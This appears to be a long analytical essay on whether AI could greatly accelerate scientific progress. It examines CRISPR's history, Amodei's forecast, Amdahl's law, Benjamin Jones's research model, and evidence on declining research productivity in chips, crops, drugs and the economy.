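| The second RNA that Cas9 needs | Unknown | 2011 |

Discovering the second RNA depended on a new instrument. Charpentier had found a promising region near the CRISPR repeats with a computer search, but couldn't follow it up without direct information about the RNA there. Machines that read millions of pieces of RNA at once then showed that the RNA from this region was one of the most common in the cell.

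The idea of editing genes with CRISPR also came earlier than Amodei suggests. In 2005 Alexander Bolotin proposed that CRISPR worked by blocking RNA, which would not have made it a tool for changing genes. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that it targets DNA, and in the same paper predicted that it could be useful outside bacteria. They applied for a patent on editing genes with it, but abandoned the application for lack of experimental evidence. So researchers had the idea as soon as an experiment gave them a reason to, and it then took another four years of laboratory work to edit a human cell with CRISPR.

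Much of that work was trial and error. Zhang heard a talk about CRISPR in February 2011 and had a weak effect in human cells by April. Making it reliable took about another year. The first version of Cas9 clumped together in one part of the cell's nucleus, so Zhang switched to Cas9 from another bacterium. The shortened guide RNA that worked for Charpentier and Doudna in a test tube worked poorly in living cells until Zhang restored a missing piece. When Lander's history appeared, Lander directed the Broad Institute, where Zhang worked, and the institute was in a patent dispute with Doudna's university. Critics accused Lander of playing down Doudna's and Charpentier's work, but they disagreed with him about credit, and the dates are not in serious doubt.

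Amodei is right that some of the delay was avoidable. Mojica's paper took 18 months to appear because four journals rejected it, and a French group with similar results had the same trouble. Few laboratories worked on CRISPR before 2007. According to Technology Networks' *Francis Mojica*, Mojica expected the 2005 discovery to have a large impact but still found CRISPR's use for editing a "wonderful surprise" in 2012, so the application evidently wasn't obvious even to the person who had studied CRISPR longest.

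Someone might also have found the immune system sooner by experiment. In 2007 researchers at the food company Danisco reported that when they exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses, the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA to their CRISPR repeats. Biologists could have done this experiment in 1990, though slowly, if they had known which stretch of DNA to read. Ishino's *E. coli* would have been a poor choice for it, because the CRISPR genes in that laboratory strain are normally switched off.

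A larger and more attentive field might have saved perhaps five of the 25 years, and a lucky guess about yoghurt bacteria could have saved more. These estimates are themselves guesses, but it is hard to see how the field could have saved close to 25 years unless DNA sequencing had also come earlier. Amodei, who lists sequencing among the major discoveries, could reply that better researchers would have sped it up too, and they probably would have. But CRISPR then looks like the last in a series of steps rather than an idea that anyone could have had in 1987. Amodei thinks that many of biology's big discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another like this, so researchers could pursue them all at once. CRISPR is a poor example of such a discovery, because Mojica needed the sequence databases and the people who built the editing tool needed Mojica's result.

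## How much more intelligence speeds up research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI to develop technology far faster than people do, but they accept that a civilisation which thought a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip still takes 1.2 hours, which is only two and a half times faster. Even with instant travel, the trip would take an hour.

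The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was interested in programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so *S* is 2.5. *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which here is 3, however large *s* becomes.

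The history of quantum computing gives a rough example. If ideas account for 15 of its 45 years, instant ideas would have made the whole process only 1.5 times faster. But Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work takes just as long, and better thinking might shorten that too. If better-chosen experiments had also halved the roughly 22 years spent on materials and fabrication, the total would have fallen to about 19 years, which is 2.4 times faster. People who disagree about the second premise, that a new technology takes years of physical work that thinking cannot replace, mostly disagree about how much better thinking can shorten that work.

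### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His 2024 essay lists five things that would still limit them. Physical processes take time, such as growing cells and manufacturing hardware. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic and so very hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster is. If small errors in a forecast grow tenfold every week, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only three weeks. The other two limits are human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

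Amodei thinks most of these limits are hard to get around in the short run but less so in the long run. An AI system can't make a mouse grow faster, but it might develop a test on cells that replaces the one on mice. Reasoning can't replace missing particle data, but an AI system might help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner.

He forecasts that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He bases this on a guess that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He argues that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many came from small projects that nobody expected much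 of.

This is reasonable evidence that talent matters, but it doesn't establish a figure of ten. Successful scientists also attract money, equipment and good students, so some of their later success would have happened even if their first success was luck. CRISPR, his main example of a discovery that came decades late, depended on DNA databases that didn't exist in the 1980s.

The more useful part of the essay is its account of delay. Amodei thinks that each experiment has an unavoidable delay, and that researchers must repeat the cycle of building and testing some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. The total time for a project is then roughly

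*T* = *n* × (*t* + *w*)

where *n* is the number of rounds, *t* is the time spent thinking in each round, and *w* is the time spent building, growing and waiting. Twenty rounds with three months of thinking and three months of waiting take ten years. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes five. If better experiments also cut the number of rounds from twenty to five, it takes fifteen months. Once thinking is fast, then, nearly everything depends on how many rounds a project needs, and that is much harder to predict than how fast a computer will run.

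Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one. The difference between shortening projects and running more of them at once explains this odd combination. A thousand years' worth of discoveries might come from a huge number of parallel projects lasting a few years each, but getting a hundred years' worth in one year would require nearly all the projects to work the first time.

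Clinical trials are the longest wait in most medical research, and Amodei argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. Statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. But a larger effect doesn't make each patient's result arrive sooner. Casgevy worked so well that about thirty patients were enough to show it, yet doctors still had to follow each one for at least a year. Amodei also says that regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. That would have left little time for volunteers to receive both doses and then catch the disease, so regulators would have had to accept weaker evidence or let doctors infect volunteers deliberately. More intelligence wouldn't settle whether either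 risk was acceptable.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives Amodei's tenfold figure from Amdahl's law. It supposes that 90 percent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 percent is a chain of new insights, each depending on the one before. Adding more AI agents speeds up only the routine part, so research can't become more than ten times faster. It would reach that limit only if the routine work became instant. If the routine work becomes ten times faster, which the paper considers plausible, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times faster and a century of progress takes 19 years. The 10 percent is an assumption, and Amodei has a different bottleneck in mind. He expects AI to produce insights quickly and then wait for experiments.

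When AI systems design better AI systems, a minimum time for each round also keeps growth from becoming infinite, as the fixed chip-making step did in the speed explosion. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount of capability, and exponential if each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor.

### Jones's model of research

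Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed sequence of steps. In practice, a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built an economic model that allows for this. It divides research into many tasks, and the rate of progress is

*Ż* = *ζ* × *Z*^*φ* × (average of *r*(*j*)^*θ* over all tasks)^(1/*θ*)

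*Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer, and *Ż* is how fast it improves. *ζ* is a constant. Past progress makes further progress easier if *φ* is positive and harder if it is negative. *r*(*j*) is the amount of task *j* that gets done. For a task done by people, this is their productivity *H* multiplied by their labour *l*. For a task done by machines, it is the machine's productivity *m* multiplied by the amount of machinery *x*. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

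How much AI helps depends on three quantities: *γ*, the share of tasks that machines do; *M*, the machines' average productivity at those tasks; and *θ*, the bottleneck parameter, which sets how much a poorly done task holds back the rest. *θ* does this by changing the kind of average in the formula. When *θ* is 1, it is the ordinary average, and a huge improvement in one task makes up for the others. When *θ* is −1, it is the harmonic average, in which low values count for much more. If two tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their ordinary average also grows without limit, but their harmonic average never exceeds 2. Jones summarized this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

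In rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on people's pay, so Jones often assumes that machines account for the other third. If *θ* is −1 and every machine task becomes infinitely productive, progress becomes 2.25 times faster. Eliminating the delay from machine tasks gives a factor of 1.5, as in Amdahl's law. Spending the whole budget on human tasks, instead of two-thirds of it, gives another factor of 1.5.

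If *u* is the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI has not improved, the ceiling on the speed-up is 1/*u*² when *θ* is −1. When *θ* is −1/2, bottlenecks are weaker and the ceiling is 1/*u*³. The first four ceilings for *θ* = −1 in the table are Jones's examples, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| Tasks at which AI makes research infinitely productive | Share of budget on the other tasks | Ceiling if *θ* = −1 | Ceiling if *θ* = −1/2 |
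|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 | 79 |
| Half of machine tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 | 216 |

The number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. Jones's example assumes that machines already do half of all tasks. For progress to become ten times faster at *θ* = −1, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans still do, even if it is infinitely good at them. If it takes over 80 percent of them, a roughly tenfold gain in machine productivity is enough.

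The ceiling of 225 assumes that microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the ceiling drops to 18. Even AI that did all the work of human researchers could then speed up progress at most 36 times.

Jones's model overestimates how much money can speed up tasks that involve waiting. It assumes that doubling the money spent on a task doubles how much of it gets done, which is roughly true of screening chemicals but wrong for following patients for five years. If money can't speed up the remaining tasks, the second factor of 1.5 disappears, and the ceiling for all machine tasks falls from 2.25 to 1.5. The multiples also apply only at first, before *φ* makes further progress harder or easier.

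### How strong the bottlenecks are

With 90 percent of human tasks automated, changing *θ* from −1 to −1/2 raises the ceiling from 225 to 3,375. A forecast that uses this model therefore needs a good estimate of *θ*, and no good estimate exists yet.

The main evidence comes from Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor's 2019 study of teams of scientists and inventors. In each of hundreds of fields, they compared the impact of a team's work with the impact of its members' other work. They estimated that *θ* was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one, so a team's impact was closer to that of its weaker members than an ordinary average would be.

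The study measures the effect of differences between people, but the forecast is about changes in machines. The way a weak co-author holds back a paper might be unrelated to the way a slow experiment holds back a brilliant AI system. The differences in ability between scientists are also tiny compared with the thousandfold or infinite gains in the model. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people, but thinks the same principles apply.

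There is some informal evidence about machines. Jones notes that a computer can fit a statistical model to a million observations in seconds, while a person would need a lifetime, yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up dramatically. Similarly, the program AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very well, but designing a drug involves many more steps, most of them experimental. These examples vary the machine, as the estimate requires, but Jones admits that nobody knows how to measure progress in economics, and the remaining questions may have become harder while computers improved. For AI research itself, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) varies computing power as well as labour, and finds strong bottlenecks if progress depends on ever larger experiments.

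A value of *θ* near −1 would undermine one of Forethought's arguments that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. Forethought estimates that this would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort if only thinking mattered. To allow for experiments and equipment, it raises the requirement to ten-thousandfold, still far below the increase it expects from AI. But this allowance assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In Jones's model with *θ* = −1, it can do so only up to the ceiling, after which a further ten-thousandfold increase in thinking achieves almost nothing.

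Forethought also argues that slow fields don't limit overall progress, because rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could outweigh a complete standstill in medicine. Jones thinks the slow fields dominate here too. By Jones's figures, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over five decades, while productivity across the economy has only about tripled, because people still need restaurant meals, schools and houses, which computers have done little to improve. Forethought and Jones are partly measuring different things. Forethought could count a burst of discoveries in a few fields as a century of technological progress, even if it made most people's lives only slightly better.

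### Doing without experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent researcher needs to wait far less than people expect, though they don't dispute that some waiting is unavoidable. They give several ways to reduce it.

The simplest way to use more intelligence in research is to think harder about existing data, which may already contain the answer. AI systems can also learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, and Forethought says simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. This should work best where researchers already know the rules, as they do for the movement of a robot's arm. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that a simulation depends on real-world measurements to set its parameters and to show where its predictions can be trusted. An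 AI system can learn more from old measurements, but it can't infer the result of a new one if the existing evidence leaves the answer open.

Researchers can also look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but unreliable tests at once. If a quick test has ten times the random error of a slow one, the average of a hundred quick tests is as precise as one slow test. But repetition doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. For example, if mice break down a drug faster than people do, testing it on a thousand mice won't correct for that difference.

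Another way is to combine several tests into one and use extra thinking to work out what the results mean. For example, suppose that exactly one of a thousand chemicals kills a certain bacterium. A biologist could mix half of them together, test the mixture, and keep halving the candidates, which takes ten tests in a row. Alternatively, she could number the chemicals in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing every chemical with a 1 in that position. She can test all ten mixtures on the same day, and the ones that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1. This saves nine rounds of waiting and needs no new equipment, though it fails if the chemicals interfere with one another.

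Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building equipment that runs experiments faster. An AI system might order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory, or it might order a bacterium that it could control by radio without waiting for people. Nobody has built anything close to this, and developing it would presumably take many rounds of ordinary experiments. Automated laboratories, in which software chooses and runs each experiment, are more practical. DeBardeleben thinks they help most where samples and procedures are standard, and much less in fields that depend on rare observations or very large facilities.

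The last suggestion is to skip the test. A designer with ten plausible theories can build a device that works whichever one is true. Space probes are a partial example. Engineers can't easily send a second probe, so they think carefully about the first and give it instruments that they can use in unplanned ways. But they also spend years testing its parts on the ground, so this approach makes the most of a rare launch without necessarily making the project quick.

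### General relativity and the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of thought replacing an experiment is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it on new data in May 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent the starlight as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this took eight years but did not delay any real progress, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

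The eight years must start in 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction, because he didn't finish the theory until November 1915. The earlier date helps the argument, because the 1911 prediction was only half the correct value and Einstein corrected it without any data from an eclipse. German astronomers travelled to Russia to photograph the eclipse of 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. If they had succeeded, they would have found that his figure was wrong a year before he corrected it.

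Mercury's orbit is also good evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves 43 seconds of arc per century (about an eightieth of a degree) further than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859. An unfinished version of Einstein's theory gave 18 seconds, and the final version gave 43. The final theory had no adjustable number he could have set to get this answer, so the match was strong confirmation even though the data were old.

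Few problems in biology or engineering are like this. A model of a cell may have hundreds of adjustable parameters, and many different models can fit the same data. Einstein also didn't have to wait for the data on Mercury, because astronomers had already made the many decades of observations needed to detect such a small movement.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested relativity in other ways, such as by putting clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day. That is right once the satellites exist, because a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and an atomic clock can easily detect that. But the test needs atomic clocks and rockets that can reach orbit. Nobody had either in 1915, and the first of each took about another forty years to develop.

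The GPS satellites are also their example of a design that works whichever theory is true. By their account, the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The usual account is that a test satellite launched in 1977 had a clock with a relativity correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about three weeks, confirmed that the clock drifted almost exactly as predicted, and then turned it on. Either way, hedging was easy because there was one question with two possible answers, and a switch cost very little. Ten such questions would have 1,024 combinations of answers. Often a design can't allow for even two answers to one question, because a drug molecule, for example, has to have one shape or another.

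Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people finding a bottleneck and removing it. The project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years for $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that most of the work took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The main burst of work came a little earlier, in 1999 and 2000, when laboratories had new machines that read many samples at once and were racing a private company, Celera.

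The Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, which is a modest gain, and the plan already assumed that sequencing would become much cheaper. The improvement in the machines is better evidence that the early slowness had very little to do with any fixed property of DNA. Reading the first human genome took over a decade, and a laboratory can now read one in about a day. But reading a genome is unusually easy to speed up with more machines, because scientists can cut the DNA into millions of pieces and read them in any order. Inventing the machines was the serial part, and each generation took years. The last 8 percent of the genome, which is full of repeated sequences, wasn't finished until 2022 because it required machines that could read much longer pieces.

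*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011) gives a more general reason to expect improvements like these. Laboratories today are short of good scientists. Loosemore argues that it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the fastest possible speed for experiments, so more or better scientists would presumably find faster ones. The conclusion is probably right, but it is not much of a coincidence for scientists to be scarce and experiments slow at the same time. A well-run laboratory spends its money on whichever is scarcer, scientists or equipment, and so ends up short of both. Loosemore also notes that companies complain about the cost of staff and not about the slowness of nature, but this may be because staff costs are something they can change.

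### Which steps have to wait

Many research steps are done in sequence only because doing them all at once would cost too much. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. Three rounds done in order take three experiments. A laboratory could finish in a single round by running all 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments it might need. Doing the same for five rounds would take 11,111 experiments. That may be worth doing with dishes of cells, but it is not feasible with clinical trials.

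Better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. If a researcher can rule out all but two of the ten possible results of each experiment in advance, three rounds can be done at once with only 7 experiments, and five rounds with 31. This is probably the most important way intelligence could replace waiting, and it requires only better guesses about what the answer might be, not the ability to deduce it without experiments.

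Other steps seem to have to happen in sequence because of how institutions work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine companies could overlap stages that normally follow one another, mainly because governments took on the financial risk. Nothing about a vaccine requires the stages to be separate, but a smarter scientist can't decide alone to overlap them.

A step is irreducibly serial if it needs a physical thing that an earlier step produces. The physicists at Los Alamos couldn't measure plutonium from a reactor until a reactor had made some, and a biologist can't test a drug on mice with a particular mutation until somebody has bred or edited the mice. Better methods may shorten each of these steps, but they can't change the order.

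The same is true when the question is itself about time. To find out whether a gene therapy causes cancer within ten years, researchers have to wait ten years unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the cancer. They can confirm that a sign is reliable only by following some patients for the full ten years, but they can then use it to test similar treatments. Even Amodei, who thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, accepts that we might not know by then whether it had worked.

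Surprises also force researchers to wait, because nobody can run every possible next experiment in advance without knowing what the possibilities are. For example, Feng Zhang had to try his first version of Cas9 in human cells to discover that it clumped. A more intelligent researcher would foresee more possibilities and so meet fewer surprises, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many fewer. For a quantum chip or a new kind of medicine, this is the largest uncertainty in how many rounds of experiments the work would take.

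For a treatment built from parts that doctors already understand, the irreducible steps may take very little time. KJ Muldoon's doctors, for example, gave him the first dose about six months after starting work. But a new kind of treatment for a slow disease might need an animal study, a small human trial and a large one, each lasting long enough to show the effect. These could easily take five or ten years even if all the thinking between them were instant. The second premise is therefore true of such treatments, but it doesn't follow that they need the decades that earlier ones took, because many of those years were spent waiting for money, better tools, or somebody to try the right experiment.

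## Why each further step of progress takes more researchers

The objection's third premise is that the resources needed for each further step grow with the complexity of the problem. These resources include researchers, experiments and computation. Researchers are the easiest to start with, because economists have decades of data on what companies and governments spend on them.

*Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity comes from it. The co-author is Charles Jones, who studies long-run economic growth, not Benjamin Jones, who modelled AI in research.

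### The idea production function

An idea production function is a formula that gives the rate of progress from the research inputs and the level already reached. Bloom and colleagues use a simple one:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level a technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. If *β* is zero, a fixed number of researchers can improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If *β* is positive, the percentage improvement that the same number of researchers can make each year shrinks as *A* rises.

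Research effort has to rise in proportion to *A*^*β* to keep growth steady. For chips, Bloom and colleagues put *β* at about 0.2. Since 2^0.2 is about 1.15, each doubling of the number of transistors takes about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the number of researchers needed grew by a factor of about 18.

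The estimated *β* for the whole American economy is 3.1, so each doubling of productivity takes between eight and nine times as many researchers as the last. Yet research productivity fell at similar yearly rates in the economy and in chip design, by about 5 percent and about 7 percent. The economy's *β* is much higher because the economy improved by less than 2 percent a year while chips improved by 35 percent, so it had far fewer doublings over which to spread a similar fall.

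*β* also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. If they counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of those on its whole surface, each doubling of the total would count as a gain of only 41 percent, and *β* would be 0.4 for the same history. This makes it risky to compare *β* between fields. The yearly fall in research productivity would be the same with either count.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

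For most of their cases, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. If a laboratory buys a machine for the price of a hundred skilled workers' salaries, the measure rises by a hundred even if the laboratory hires nobody.

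"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research on particular diseases by counting scientific papers or clinical trials, because good spending figures were not available. It measures progress in the economy as a whole by total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment do not explain.

| Case | Measure of progress | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
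|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip, up a steady 35% a year | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield, up about 1.5% a year | Up 6- to 24-fold | Down by roughly similar factors |
| Cancers and heart disease, from around 1970 | Years of life saved by falling death rates | Varies by disease | Down 1.2- to 25-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Total factor productivity, growing more slowly than before | Up about 20-fold | Down 41-fold |

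The range for crops reflects differences between the crops and in which research is counted. The narrower measure covers only research on seeds, and the broader one adds research on weedkillers and pesticides. The range for diseases is wide partly because research effort can be measured by counting either papers or clinical trials. For all cancers together, research productivity hardly fell if effort is measured by papers, but fell several-fold if it is measured by trials.

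Chips provide the strongest evidence, because anyone can count transistors and hardly any other technology has improved so steadily for so long. The economy provides the weakest, because its productivity can fall in a recession, or when a new law makes firms less efficient, even if people have as many ideas as before.

### Why the next idea costs more

The most familiar explanation is that people find the easy ideas first, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. But progress can become harder even if nobody looks for the easy ideas first. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as repeated draws from a pool of possible techniques, where a draw is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The tenth draw has a one in ten chance of doing that, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. On average, ten draws produce about three improvements, a hundred produce about five, and a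 thousand produce between seven and eight. Researchers therefore need about ten times as many total draws for every two or three further improvements. More intelligent researchers could reject bad techniques without trying them, which is like drawing faster, but improvements would still become rarer.

In 2009, Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, which he called the burden of knowledge. New researchers have to learn what earlier ones discovered before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. They can train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in bigger teams. Jones found all three trends among American inventors. Each decade, their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the average team grew by about 17 percent.

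Those figures are too small to explain the eighteenfold fall in research productivity for chips. Over four decades, the later start shortens a career by about two and a half years, and teams nearly double in size. If chip designers resemble other inventors, these two changes together might halve what each researcher produces.

The burden of knowledge also matters to forecasters because it may slow computer programs less than people. Thorstad argued that rising difficulty is a feature of problems, not of whoever works on them. But the burden of knowledge comes partly from each person having to learn the subject from the beginning. Once a computer program has learned something, its owner can copy the program.

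The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that progress takes more and more resources because of the instruments it requires. Scientists begin with whatever they can study using cheap equipment. Once they have explored the temperatures, pressures or energies it can reach, they need more powerful equipment to find anything new. Rescher thought that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the total effort, so a steady flow of them requires resources that grow exponentially.

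Particle accelerators are a good example of this pattern. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, built in 1931, was about 11 centimetres across, gave particles an energy of 80,000 electronvolts and reportedly cost $25. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva is 27 kilometres in circumference, gives protons nearly 7 trillion electronvolts and cost roughly $5 billion. The energy increased about 85 million times and the cost, after inflation, about 14 million times. Each electronvolt became cheaper, but physicists needed so many more of them that each machine cost far more than the last. The collider's main discovery, the Higgs boson, came in 2012. Its proposed successor would be 91 kilometres in circumference and cost around 15 billion Swiss francs, and nobody knows whether it would find a new particle.

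Rescher's argument is less convincing for fields that can change their instruments. DNA sequencing, for example, became cheaper through new methods rather than bigger machines. New methods could make accelerators cheaper too. Physicists have accelerated electrons in laboratory plasmas over far shorter distances than ordinary accelerators need, though nobody has yet built a collider this way.

### New drugs per billion dollars

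Drug development shows perhaps the most striking decline in research productivity. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated how many new drugs American regulators had approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about eightyfold. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

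Only some of the causes they suggested involve ideas running out. One of the others is that a new drug has to be better than the old ones, which stay on the market and become cheap when their patents expire. A company with a good new treatment for high cholesterol has to compete with statins that cost pennies a day. Regulators also became stricter after each scandal and rarely relaxed the rules. Even a company that found drug candidates as easily today as in 1960 would get fewer approvals for its money.

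The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. In 2020 Scannell and others reported that approvals per billion dollars had begun to rise, and attributed this partly to better genetic evidence about which drugs would work. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for new drugs fell elevenfold between 1970 and 2007, but had recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

It is doubtful that the improvement has continued. American drug approvals averaged about 50 a year from 2017 to 2024, twice the rate of the 2000s, but they stayed near that level while research spending kept rising. More than half of recent approvals were also for rare-disease drugs, which often need only small trials, so the number of approvals can rise faster than the benefit to patients.

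### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

J. Bradford DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to an early draft, which put the rise in chip researchers at 25-fold. DeLong counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times. He didn't find it surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. Exponential growth is easy to write down, but that is no reason to expect it by default from a fixed number of people.

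Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) showed in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* how much measured research productivity depends on whether each idea is assumed to add a fixed percentage or a fixed number of transistors to a chip. If the number is fixed, productivity rose about 64,000-fold from 1971 to 2014, because the annual gain in transistors per chip grew over a million-fold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold.

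In the formula, the number of transistors each researcher adds is proportional to *A*^(1−*β*), which rises with *A* whenever *β* is below 1. DeLong's measure therefore reverses the result for chips, where *β* is 0.2, but not for the economy, where *β* is 3.1 and even the absolute gain per researcher has fallen about twelvefold. It doesn't reverse the result for crops either, because their yields grew by roughly the same number of bushels each year while research effort multiplied.

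For medicine, Guzey and colleagues have to choose a measure that favours their conclusion even more. If life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research productivity rose slightly between 1975 and 2006. But this assumes that each further year of life takes more ideas than the last, which most people would call progress getting harder.

The critics make a stronger objection when they say that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues measure medicine in years gained because life expectancy has risen in a fairly straight line, but they use percentages for crops, whose yields have also risen in a straight line. Choosing the measure to fit the past makes the output of ideas look constant by definition. Research productivity must then fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is moving.

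Their criticism of total factor productivity is also strong. Total factor productivity fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, but few people would conclude that Italian technology got worse over that period.

Guzey and colleagues also looked for assumptions that would eliminate the eighteenfold rise for chips. Counting only semiconductor research, as Bloom and colleagues do in one of their estimates, reduces it to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then halve this by assuming that much semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors. Assuming that the most talented people left for software removes the remaining fourfold rise. If old companies have also become half as efficient,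 the number of researchers falls. They call even a constant number extremely unlikely, and meant the exercise to show how uncertain the eighteenfold figure is.

The last two adjustments also explain the rise, but chip firms would still need more people, whether the cause was less talented recruits or bureaucracy. More intelligent AI might help with a shortage of talent, but it's less clear how it would help with bureaucracy.

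In a reply printed with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They had chosen exponential growth as their measure because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They argued that if exponentially growing effort yields only linear progress in some fields, exponential progress there must be even harder. They also asked whether anyone believes that as many researchers of the same quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

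For forecasting progress in chips, the reply is good enough. To predict when chips will be twice as good, a forecaster needs to know how many researchers the next doubling will take, and that number is the same whether or not anyone describes the ideas behind the doubling as harder to find.

### Patents, profits and less able researchers

In the largest recent challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) look at ideas more directly. They object that nobody in this debate had observed *β*. When growth falls behind research spending, economists attribute the whole gap to *β* and can always find a value that fits. But the gap might have other causes, such as regulation or weak competition. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, so that yields stagnate even though the plant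 breeders are doing well.

Fort and colleagues linked patents to nearly all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose, and so did breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent in the late 1970s and by about 4.8 percent in the 2010s. Patents also remained a good sign of growth. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. The part of firms' growth that their own patents did not predict declined from the early 1990s.

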